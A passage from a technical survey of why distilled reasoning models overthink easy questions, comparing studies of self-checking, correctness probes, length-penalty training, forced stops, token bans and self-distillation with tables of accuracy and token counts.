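Checking is therefore easiest to justify for a student that often gets its first answer wrong. DeepSeek's 1.5B student looks like a good candidate, since it scored only 81.5% on S1-Bench, where the four conventional models answered every question correctly.

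S1-Bench counts badly formatted replies as wrong, so the table separates formatting failures from wrong answers. The last column gives the smallest ratio of $c$ to $h$ at which checking would be worthwhile, using the error rate among well-formatted replies as a rough estimate of $e$.

| Student | Badly formatted or endless | Well formatted but wrong | Error rate among well-formatted replies | Ratio needed |
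|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 2.4% | 16.1% | 16.5% | 5 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 24 |
| s1.1, 7B | 11.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | about 230 |

Formatting errors account for nearly all of the gap between the 7B s1.1 student, which scored 88.6%, and the model it started from, which was right every time. When the student closed its reasoning properly, it was almost always right, so its checks had hardly any errors to fix.

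The best evidence that thinking can help a small model on trivial queries comes from Qwen3-1.7B. At temperature 0, it scored 98.1% with thinking off and 99.5% with thinking on, a gain of six questions out of 422, but it used about five times as many tokens. The gain may have come from working through the question before the first answer rather than from checking afterwards.

The 1.5B DeepSeek student has more to gain from repeated checking, and it does recover from some mistakes. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to look for errors in the traces and found that the less accurate models often reached a correct final answer after a wrong intermediate conclusion. Yet one in six of the 1.5B student's well-formatted replies was still wrong after the checking, and in some of these the correct answer had appeared earlier in the trace.

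### Right answers checked away

In one published case, the 7B s1.1 student had to add 1.5 and 3.5. It got 5 by adding the whole numbers and the halves separately, and got 5 again by treating the numbers as dollars. Then it checked once more, wrote that 10 plus 35 equals 45, moved the decimal point, and answered 4.5. Such cases are rare for this student, since only about eight of its 2,110 sampled replies were well formatted and wrong.

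Checks on factual questions can fail for a different reason. Subtraction can test a sum independently, but a student that checks a fact from memory relies on the same memory that produced the answer. When asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in, DeepSeek's 7B student rejected Sydney almost immediately and proposed Petersham. It then said it should double-check, recalled a shopping centre in Petersham, and took this as confirmation. Relying on the same memory may be one reason why the 1.5B student, which also writes long traces on factual questions, got only 75% of them right.

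Harder problems make it easier to measure how often checking changes an answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies disagree about the value of reflection. Some credit it with preventing reasoning from breaking down, while others find it superficial.

*First Try Matters* (2025) has the most useful numbers. Kang, Deng and colleagues collected 3,427 responses to competition mathematics from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students. A language model marked every proposed answer in the responses, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of its marks. A program then compared each proposed answer with the one before it.

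More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first proposed answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. A developer might accept the extra tokens for that gain on a hard problem, but the models reflected more on the easier tests, where the first answer came earlier and, as Chen and colleagues had found, was usually right already.

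Kang and colleagues also tested whether students learn to correct themselves from a teacher's checks. They took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them after the first proposed answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The teacher then wrote a final answer from each cut point. They fine-tuned two conventional models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each resulting set, keeping the total number of training tokens equal.

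Among students trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, those trained on six answers per trace were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. So although the student gains little by writing its own checks, the teacher's checks seem useful as training material, perhaps because they show several ways of solving the same problem. This helps explain why a developer who selects training data for accuracy might keep them.

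### When reasoning past the answer does harm

*Thinking Past the Answer* (June 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, where a model continues past a correct answer and keeps it, from harmful overthinking, where it continues and ends up wrong. To find when a model first has the answer, the researchers cut each trace after every step, added a phrase that forces an immediate answer, and graded that answer. They then compared accuracy at the natural end of the trace with accuracy at the first point where the forced answer was right.

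| Model | Test | Correct at the natural end | Correct at some point in the trace | Lost the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Intern-S1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Intern-S1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These losses aren't directly comparable to the much smaller changes that Kang and colleagues report. Kang and colleagues counted answers that the model itself proposed, while a forced answer may be a guess that the model would never have offered.

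Guessing matters especially on GPQA, which is multiple-choice. With four options, a model that guessed at random after each step would pick the right one at least once within ten steps 94% of the time, and Qwen3's traces averaged 125 steps. This exaggerates the effect, because a real model's successive answers are not independent. The researchers reply that in their image tests, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11%), the reverse of what guessing would produce. The reply is fair, though the two kinds of question may differ in other ways. AIME answers are hard to guess, but the two 2025 contests together have only 30 problems.

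The gain from stopping at the first correct point also cannot be achieved in practice, because finding that point requires knowing the correct answer. Stopping the image-reading models once the forced answer had stayed the same for two or five steps made the traces much shorter but did not reduce the rate of harm.

Neither GPQA nor AIME contains trivial queries, so these rates may not apply to queries like "2+3". A student that gives its next step a high probability has fewer chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. Going by S1-Bench's accuracy figures, at most 4% of the 7B DeepSeek student's replies could have made that change and still been well formatted, even if every well-formatted wrong reply had first reached the right answer.

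Good and bad checking can also look alike. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME 2024 and counted numbers that a trace calculated at least three times. Among the shortest fifth of traces, those with wrong answers had 14.6 such recalculations per 100 words, and those with right answers had 4.9. Length therefore can't explain the difference, but difficulty might, since a model stuck on a hard problem is likely both to recalculate and to fail.

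They then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded stretches of reasoning leading to a right answer and penalised those leading away from one. Compared with a model trained by the same method without these rewards and penalties, it abandoned approaches 41% less often and noted contradictions 13% more often. Its traces were about as long, and its average accuracy over four tests was 59.4%, up from 58.1%, although it did worse on one of them. Some checking on hard problems is evidently worth keeping, but this training rewarded checks by their results, which supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces does not.

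### Remarks that a question is easy

If most checks on trivial queries achieve nothing, a student could save tokens by recognising an easy question at the start. On S1-Bench, GPT-4o sorted the models' opening comments on difficulty into easy, neutral and difficult. Most models, however, wrote more than their average after calling a question easy.

The comparison doesn't show that calling a question easy makes a reply longer, partly because it mixes types of question. Comments that a question was easy were most common on reasoning questions, and some models write longer replies to those than average. Qwen3-8B, for example, averages 854 tokens on English reasoning questions and 683 on all English questions. DeepSeek's students mostly don't show this difference in English, so the mix of question types can't explain their results as easily.

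The models' comments on difficulty are also unreliable. Across all the models, the most common Chinese remark calling a question a bit complicated and the most common one calling a question simple each appeared 308 times. Small conventional models always answer these questions correctly. In the three models where the researchers measured it, replies that opened with "easy" also had higher average entropy, meaning the probabilities were spread over more possible next tokens. The researchers suggest that the models doubt their own first impression. A phrase such as "this looks simple" could equally be a habit of style with little connection to what follows.

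The activations carry a more orderly signal of difficulty. The difficulty probe described earlier was trained on only one English and one Chinese question from each of S1-Bench's 28 types, plus an equal number of AIME problems. The table shows how many MATH-500 problems it labelled as hard.

| Difficulty level | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 46.5% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 43.3% |
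| 3 | 56.7% | 60.9% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 81.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | 92.5% | 91.1% |

The signal separates the levels better in the 7B student than in the 1.5B, which would be consistent with a smaller student representing difficulty less precisely. But two models are too few to establish that, and the earlier caveat about question length and vocabulary applies to both.

### A readable sign that the answer is right

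For a model, recognising that it has answered a question is a different task from recognising that the question is easy. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined five of DeepSeek's student models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B for a sign of whether their answers were correct.

They split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new line of reasoning, then merged the pieces so that each contained one intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether that answer was right. They then trained a small classifier to predict this judgment from the reasoning model's final-layer activations at the last token of the piece. In many cases, a weighted sum of the activations worked about as well as a more complicated classifier, so the information could be read from them fairly directly.

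They measured the probe by how often it gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one when each is picked at random. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for DeepSeek's 8B student, with a separate probe for each training set:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
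| Logic questions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues report that every probe scored above 0.7 on the kind of problem it was trained on, but their own result for this student on logic questions is 0.67. The signal is clear in mathematics and carries over well between GSM8K and MATH. A probe trained on GSM8K does little better than chance on logic questions, so there may be no single sign of correctness that works for every subject.

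The smallest student, the 1.5B model, has the signal too. The probe's confidence differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of only 0.04 on GSM8K, but by 0.14 on AIME.

Some of the information is present before the student gives its answer. For the 8B student on MATH, the probe was right 79% of the time at its best, and about ten points less often halfway through a line of reasoning. An outside program that ended the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough cut token use by up to 24% without lowering the student's accuracy.

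Training on long traces may even have strengthened the student's internal signal of whether its answer is correct. When Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a conventional model from the same family as the 8B student, it did much worse than the probe trained on the student. The student therefore appears to have acquired at least part of what verification needs, which complicates the conclusion in *CoTJudger* that distillation often passes on wordiness without the ability to verify. The comparison is imperfect, because the conventional model wrote different, shorter solutions.

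The probe could also be detecting something that only correlates with correctness. A student gets more easy problems right than hard ones, so a probe that detected only difficulty would still score above chance. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would rule this out.

### Why a sign of correctness might go unused

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about correctness but fail to use it. If they are right, the third explanation of overthinking needs to specify what the student lacks. The student would need to learn something new to stop at the right time if it couldn't distinguish a finished problem from an unfinished one, but if it already has that information, it would only need a stronger connection between the information and the end-of-thinking token.

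Copying would explain why the connection between the student's internal sign of correctness and when it stops is weak. Suppose the teacher ends its reasoning after a right answer with probability 0.25, however clear its own internal sign of correctness is. The student's loss is then lowest when it also stops with probability 0.25. A clearer sign in the student's activations can't improve that prediction, so linking the sign to stopping wouldn't lower the loss. If the teacher were more likely to stop when its sign was clear, the student would lower its loss by learning the same link.

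Zhang and colleagues did not probe DeepSeek-R1, so whether the teacher also has a sign of correctness is untested. But QwQ-32B, which owes its reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning, has a similar sign, so it is not unique to distilled students. The forced-stop test on a Qwen3 student is also consistent with such a sign, since ending the reasoning sometimes produced a correct answer that the student had not given on its own.

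However, the correctness probe, like the difficulty probe, shows only that the information is present. The classifier learned to find it from thousands of labelled answers, and the student may choose its next token using entirely different features. But Hu and colleagues describe work that connects signs of correctness in particular layers with how models reflect, so a student may use the information to some extent and still write far too much.

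None of these correctness probes used trivial queries. GSM8K is the closest, and the weak results on logic questions leave it unclear whether a student's activations contain a signal that its answer is correct after it names a chemical element or a number that begins with 8. On arithmetic as simple as "2+3", a student hardly needs this signal, because stopping at the first answer would almost always work. Researchers could test whether the signal affects stopping by strengthening it in a student's activations just after the first "5" and measuring whether the end-of-thinking token becomes more likely.

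## What shorter traces, length penalties and forced stops reveal about the cause

Developers have tried to make reasoning models write less by changing the traces a student trains on, training the finished student further, and intervening while the model writes. Each remedy also helps test what causes overthinking, because the copying, looping and stopping explanations predict different side effects.

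But a remedy can work without fixing the original fault. Training that doubles a student's chance of stopping after each solution round halves its average number of rounds, whether that chance was low because the teacher's was low or because the student had learned it badly. In Pipis and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature removed most loops without correcting the errors behind them. A fall in length alone is therefore weak evidence about the cause. It is more useful to know which questions get shorter replies, what happens to accuracy, and whether small students respond differently from large ones.

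### Training on shorter traces

If students copy the length of their training traces, shorter traces should shorten replies for students of every size. If they learn the traces imperfectly, simpler traces should help small students most. If they see too few endings to learn when to stop, shorter traces should lead more responses to finish, because a set of 300-token solutions contains twenty times as many endings per token as a set of 6,000-token traces.

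A direct test supported the copying prediction. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), a student trained on whole traces averaged 189 tokens on GSM8K. Students trained on traces pruned to 90%, 80% and 70% of their length averaged 161, 148 and 134 tokens. The replies shrank roughly in proportion to the training traces. They were short to begin with, so the result applies to ordinary wordiness and not to runaway replies.

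*MI-Distillation* (2026) blended teachers as Kim and colleagues did, but used much larger ones, mixing QwQ-32B with the conventional Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in varying proportions. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The length of their reasoning varied smoothly with the blend, as expected if they were copying the teacher, but their accuracy was usually highest at an intermediate blend. Copying does not predict this peak, which the paper attributes to a balance between how much reasoning the traces contain and how much of it a small student can learn.

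The best evidence on student size comes from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025). They trained two versions of each of ten conventional student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One version learned from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview and the other from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests, from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

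| Student | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 58.2% | 54.3% |

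Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better after training on short solutions, and every larger one did better after training on long traces, as imperfect learning predicts. Li and colleagues also found that a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general model of the same size, which supports the same explanation. They conjecture that small students struggle mainly because they lack knowledge of the subject. In Pipis and colleagues' terms, a student with more mathematical knowledge can identify the next step more often.

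But the test itself may have caused some of the gap. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding by default, so a 1.5B student trained on long traces could have lost many points by getting stuck in loops that a higher temperature would have prevented.

Trained on a mixture of one long trace for every four short solutions, the 3B Qwen student averaged 45.9% and the 3B Llama student 35.1%, better than with either kind alone. The mixture may matter less when there is more data, since Luo and colleagues' small students recovered much of their lost accuracy just by training on more long traces.

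Li and colleagues did not test trivial queries. Their easiest test was GSM8K, where the 3B Qwen student scored 80.0% after training on long traces, 82.0% after short ones and 81.4% after the mixture. These differences are small and concern accuracy rather than length. The experiment therefore shows that small students have difficulty learning from long traces, but not that this difficulty lengthens their replies to easy questions. However, the tokens whose rank among the student's predictions shifted most after training on long traces were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which points towards copying.

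### How a length penalty works

A developer can also leave the traces alone and train the finished student by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on length. A simple version is

$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer in } y \text{ is correct}] - \beta\,\frac{|y|}{C}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of response $y$ in tokens, $C$ is the length limit and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The student generates several responses to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

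Suppose a student answers "2+3" four times, correctly each time, in 40, 200, 600 and 900 tokens. Without a penalty, all four responses earn a reward of 1, so training doesn't favor any of them. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $C = 1{,}000$, they earn 0.98, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55. The average is about 0.78, so training makes the two shorter responses more likely and the two longer ones less likely.

The same reward can teach the student to give up quickly on hard problems, because when all four responses are wrong, the shortest still gets the highest reward. A developer can avoid this by applying the length penalty only to correct responses.

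On the copying view, training with a length penalty should barely reduce accuracy on easy questions, because the extra text is a habit that doesn't contribute to the answer. On the looping view, a penalty should do little for accuracy on hard problems, because it doesn't supply the step that a stuck student is missing. On the stopping view, the effect depends on whether a student can tell that it has finished. If it can, a penalty may be enough to stop the overthinking. Otherwise, the penalty will cut off good and bad reasoning alike, and accuracy should fall even on easy questions.

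### DeepSeek's students after further training

*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* tested five such methods, each applied to DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students. ShorterBetter, Laser-D and TLMRE use length-based rewards. AdaptThink and AutoThink train the model to choose between writing a reasoning trace and skipping it. These are the results for the 1.5B student:

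| Further training | S1-Bench: tokens | S1-Bench: correct | AIME 2024: tokens | AIME 2024: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 489 | 81.5% | 12,339 | 28.1% |
| ShorterBetter | 143 | 86.7% | 4,328 | 18.9% |
| Laser-D | 353 | 85.6% | 5,750 | 34.2% |
| TLMRE | 185 | 87.2% | 9,459 | 31.6% |
| AdaptThink | 365 | 84.8% | 6,670 | 31.0% |
| AutoThink | 111 | 60.1% | 9,514 | 34.6% |

TLMRE's result is the most informative. TLMRE cut replies to easy questions by 62% while accuracy rose on S1-Bench, AIME and MATH-500. The student could evidently stop much sooner without losing accuracy, which counts against the idea that it can't detect when it has finished. But the result doesn't show whether the student was copying long traces or had a stopping problem in which it lacked only an incentive to stop.

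TLMRE raised the student's accuracy on the easy questions in S1-Bench by 5.7 points. Endless replies made up 2.4% of the original student's replies, so eliminating them could have added at most 2.4 points. Some of the gain must therefore have come from questions that the student used to finish but get wrong. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers directly, which may have contributed as much to the gain as brevity did.

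ShorterBetter cut almost as much from the smaller student's output on contest problems as on easy questions, and that student's AIME accuracy fell by about nine points, or about three problems out of 30. The 7B student's average output on AIME halved, from 10,490 tokens to 5,288, but its accuracy there hardly changed (52.9% before and 53.3% after), although it lost more than five points on MATH-500. The smaller student may depend more on long working to solve hard problems, perhaps because each of its steps is less reliable.

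The methods also shortened different questions by very different proportions:

| Further training of the 1.5B student | Cut on S1-Bench | Cut on MATH-500 | Cut on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShorterBetter | 71% | 80% | 65% |
| Laser-D | 28% | 66% | 53% |
| TLMRE | 62% | 57% | 23% |
| AdaptThink | 25% | 68% | 46% |
| AutoThink | 77% | 60% | 23% |

Laser-D and AdaptThink cut the length of contest solutions by half or nearly half, but shortened easy replies by only about a quarter. If one general tendency to continue governed all of a student's replies, a penalty that weakened it should have shortened them all by a similar share. S1-Bench attributes the gap to poor generalisation from the training problems. Like the earlier differences between mathematics and simple instructions, this gap suggests that a student learns how long to write partly by type of question.

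Even the better results leave some excess. TLMRE's 185 tokens are more than four times the conventional models' 42.

### When the student skips the trace

The AdaptThink models skipped their reasoning trace less often on the easier of two benchmarks, the reverse of what choosing by difficulty would produce. The 1.5B version skipped it on 77% of MATH-500 problems but only 24% of the easier S1-Bench questions, and the 7B version did much the same (77% and 26%). The models seem to have learned to skip the trace on a familiar kind of mathematics problem, and they still reason at length when asked for the symbol for oxygen.

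AutoThink has the opposite problem. The 1.5B version skipped the trace on 91% of S1-Bench questions and answered only 60.1% correctly, 21 points lower than before. Even if every reply with a trace was wrong, about a third of the replies without one were wrong too. On MATH-500 it skipped the trace 71% of the time and still scored 84.0%, so at least 55% of all its responses were correct without a trace.

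This suggests that some of what a student writes on an easy question is useful. The smallest DeepSeek student comes from a model specialised in mathematics, and on general questions its trace may help it, for example, to recall a fact or work out what the question asks for. AutoThink's training may also have damaged its direct replies. The 7B version lost much less, scoring 91.8% with an average of 66 tokens, compared with 95.2% with 454.

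### Deadlines and reminders

Pu and colleagues tried to curb overthinking without any training of the student. Their method, ThoughtTerminator, has three stages.

1. **Scheduling.** A separate model, fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sorts the question into one of ten levels of difficulty. The deadline is the average length of the shortest correct answers to training questions at that level. The prompt then asks the student to answer within that many tokens.
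2. **Running.** Every 250 tokens, or halfway to the deadline if that comes sooner, the software inserts a sentence into the student's own text, in the first person, giving the number of tokens used and the number left. It also looks for an answer in the required format and ends the response as soon as it finds one.
3. **Terminating.** If the deadline passes without an answer, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is up and forces the student to write a final answer.

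Accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for DeepSeek's 1.5B student and from 0.73 to 0.81 for the 7B, but fell from 0.92 to 0.80 for the 8B and from 0.94 to 0.80 for QwQ-32B. All five models tested finished between 0.79 and 0.81, which suggests that the method determined the score more than the model did.

These figures seem to show the share of questions the student got right at least once in ten attempts, rather than ordinary accuracy. For the 1.5B student, they match the average of that share across MATH-500, GPQA and ZebraLogic. This measure is generous, especially for multiple-choice questions, where a forced guess will often be right by luck. The same student's single-attempt results, given with its average tokens, are a clearer measure. They include a bare cut-off, in which the software forced an answer at the deadline without warning.

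| Test | No intervention | Bare cut-off | ThoughtTerminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUMB500 mathematics | 58% (3,570) | 37% (377) | 67% (447) |
| MATH-500 | 47% (3,015) | 52% (1,938) | 48% (1,590) |
| GPQA | 15% (2,815) | 20% (922) | 21% (1,279) |
| ZebraLogic | 3% (3,861) | 22% (1,254) | 19% (1,368) |

On GPQA and ZebraLogic, the bare cut-off did about as well as the full method, so most of the gain came from making the student give an answer at all. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. The same student scored 82.1% on MATH-500 in the S1-Bench tests, where it averaged 5,534 tokens. Pu and colleagues' setup may have cut many responses short or failed to detect their answers, in which case part of the gain came from correcting a problem with the test.

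The DUMB500 row bears most directly on trivial queries. Cutting the student off after several hundred tokens lowered its accuracy by 21 points. There would have been almost no drop if the student always reached the answer within a line or two and then only rechecked it. In many responses, it apparently hadn't yet reached an answer it could give, which fits the earlier finding that even the first solution round is slow.

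With a deadline in the prompt and reminders along the way, the same student got two-thirds of the questions right in only slightly more tokens. So it could solve them faster but ordinarily didn't. This is hard to explain if the length comes from steps the student can't learn. It is consistent with the student having copied a way of working, and also with it needing an outside signal to finish.

The 3,570 tokens in that row are probably not typical of one reply. Pu and colleagues report an average of 9,402 tokens on DUMB500 for Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional model that averages 42 on S1-Bench. A few runaway responses may therefore dominate both the 9,402 and the 3,570 averages.

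### Asking for a short answer

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for a shorter response. Srivastava and colleagues tested models on their basic arithmetic problems with three prompts: a standard prompt, one that asked for the answer without explanation, and one that asked for it in as few tokens as possible.

| Prompt | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4 | Ratio of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.2% in 6,066 tokens | 78.9% in 379 tokens | 16.0 |
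| Concise | 70.9% in 3,457 tokens | 78.2% in 287 tokens | 12.0 |
| Fewest tokens | 68.3% in 2,235 tokens | 77.5% in 235 tokens | 9.5 |

The last ratio is higher than the 5.9 given earlier because Phi-4 also wrote less when asked to be brief. The smaller Phi-4-mini-reasoning followed the same pattern. Its output fell from 3,172 tokens to 1,523, and its accuracy dropped by 3.4 points.

Phi-4-reasoning can write less on request, but it still used more than 2,000 tokens when told to give only the answer. Copying can explain why the request only partly worked, because a model trained on long traces for nearly every problem would have had little practice at following such requests. The stopping view can explain it too, since a request for brevity doesn't help a model detect when its answer is ready.

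A hard limit lowered scores much more than a request did. With responses cut off at 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning scored 53.5%, while Qwen3-1.7B fell from 70.2% to 30.7% and Qwen3-8B from 82.1% to 28.4%. The share of the 1.7B model's responses that followed the required format also fell, from 87% to 43%, so many of its failures were probably responses with no answer to grade. Unlike ThoughtTerminator, this test did not force a final answer, and most of the problems involve long lists of numbers. The drop in scores reflects how late these models give their answers more than how much reasoning the problems need.

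Srivastava and colleagues also gave the models a calculator and tools for running code. If Phi-4-reasoning checked its sums repeatedly because it couldn't do them reliably, a calculator should have shortened its responses. Instead, its responses grew from 6,066 tokens to 8,234, while accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Using a tool takes tokens too, but Phi-4's responses grew by only about 500. For this model at least, difficulty with arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main reason for the repeated checking.

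### Banning "wait"

A more targeted intervention removes the words that usually introduce a check. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek-R1's responses to 920 past AIME problems. They then prevented the student from using certain characteristic words, including "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but". They used GPT-4o to count the attempts at another approach and the reflections on progress in each response.

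| Test | Correct, no ban | Correct, words banned | New approaches per response | Reflections per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2% | 50.3% | 7.9 → 4.4 | 7.6 → 4.6 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 34.6% | 26.4% | 9.3 → 4.8 | 8.0 → 4.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0% | 56.0% | 7.6 → 4.4 | 6.9 → 4.4 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 5.4 → 2.8 | 5.8 → 3.5 |

In most cases, more than half of the changes of approach and reflections remained despite the ban. In one response to an AIME problem about a four-digit number, the student switched from English to Chinese mid-solution to write that the method might take too long and that there might be a better one. Later it wrote "but wait a moment" in Chinese and went back to look for something it had missed.

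The student can switch to another expression of doubt without intending to evade the ban. Banning certain tokens sets their probability to zero and leaves the rest in proportion. If the student assigns most of its probability to expressing doubt, the most likely remaining token may be a synonym or the same phrase in another language.

The student kept checking after the vocabulary was gone, so it had learned to check at certain points in a solution, not just to copy particular words. This supports the version of the copying view in which students learn what kind of step tends to come next. It is also compatible with the looping view, since a student with no good way forward will take another easy step when one becomes unavailable. The stopping view makes no clear prediction here.

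The student in this experiment has 32 billion parameters, and none of the tests contains trivial queries. The ban lowered accuracy by 10.9 points on AIME 2024 but by only 2.1 on MATH-500, the easiest test. On still easier questions, it might barely reduce accuracy, but it also might not shorten the output much if the student switches to other wording that expresses doubt.

### What hesitation is worth on hard problems

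Some training removes hesitation as a side effect. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models by on-policy self-distillation. The teacher was again a copy of the student that could see a reference solution. They tested the models on three sets of contest problems, allowing up to 38,912 tokens per response.

| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
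|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

All five models got worse, and among the three standard Qwen3 models the smallest lost the most. Responses also became shorter, and words of doubt and checking became rarer even relative to length. Verification words such as "check" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while backtracking and hedging words fell by less.

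The likely reason is that a teacher given the solution has little need to reconsider. In one response that was heading for a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The teacher gave both words much lower probabilities than the student had, so training discouraged them. In another response, which ended correctly, the same teacher strongly penalised the word "but" at a point where the student was reconsidering. Training therefore makes the student reconsider less, although it still needs to do so at test time, when it won't have the solution.

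A comparison with ordinary on-policy distillation supports this. When the Qwen3-8B teacher couldn't see the solution, the 1.7B student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% and wrote "wait" about as often as before. When the teacher could see the solution, the student fell to 35.0% and wrote "wait" a third less often. Both runs limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, so that limit can't account for the difference.

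Kaur and colleagues don't claim that the loss of hesitation caused the loss of accuracy, since seeing the solution also changes the teacher's scores on many other tokens. With output limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better, and they fell behind only with limits of around 32,000 tokens or more. The checks they lost therefore seem to have helped mainly late in long attempts at hard problems, and a reply to "2+3" should never get that long.
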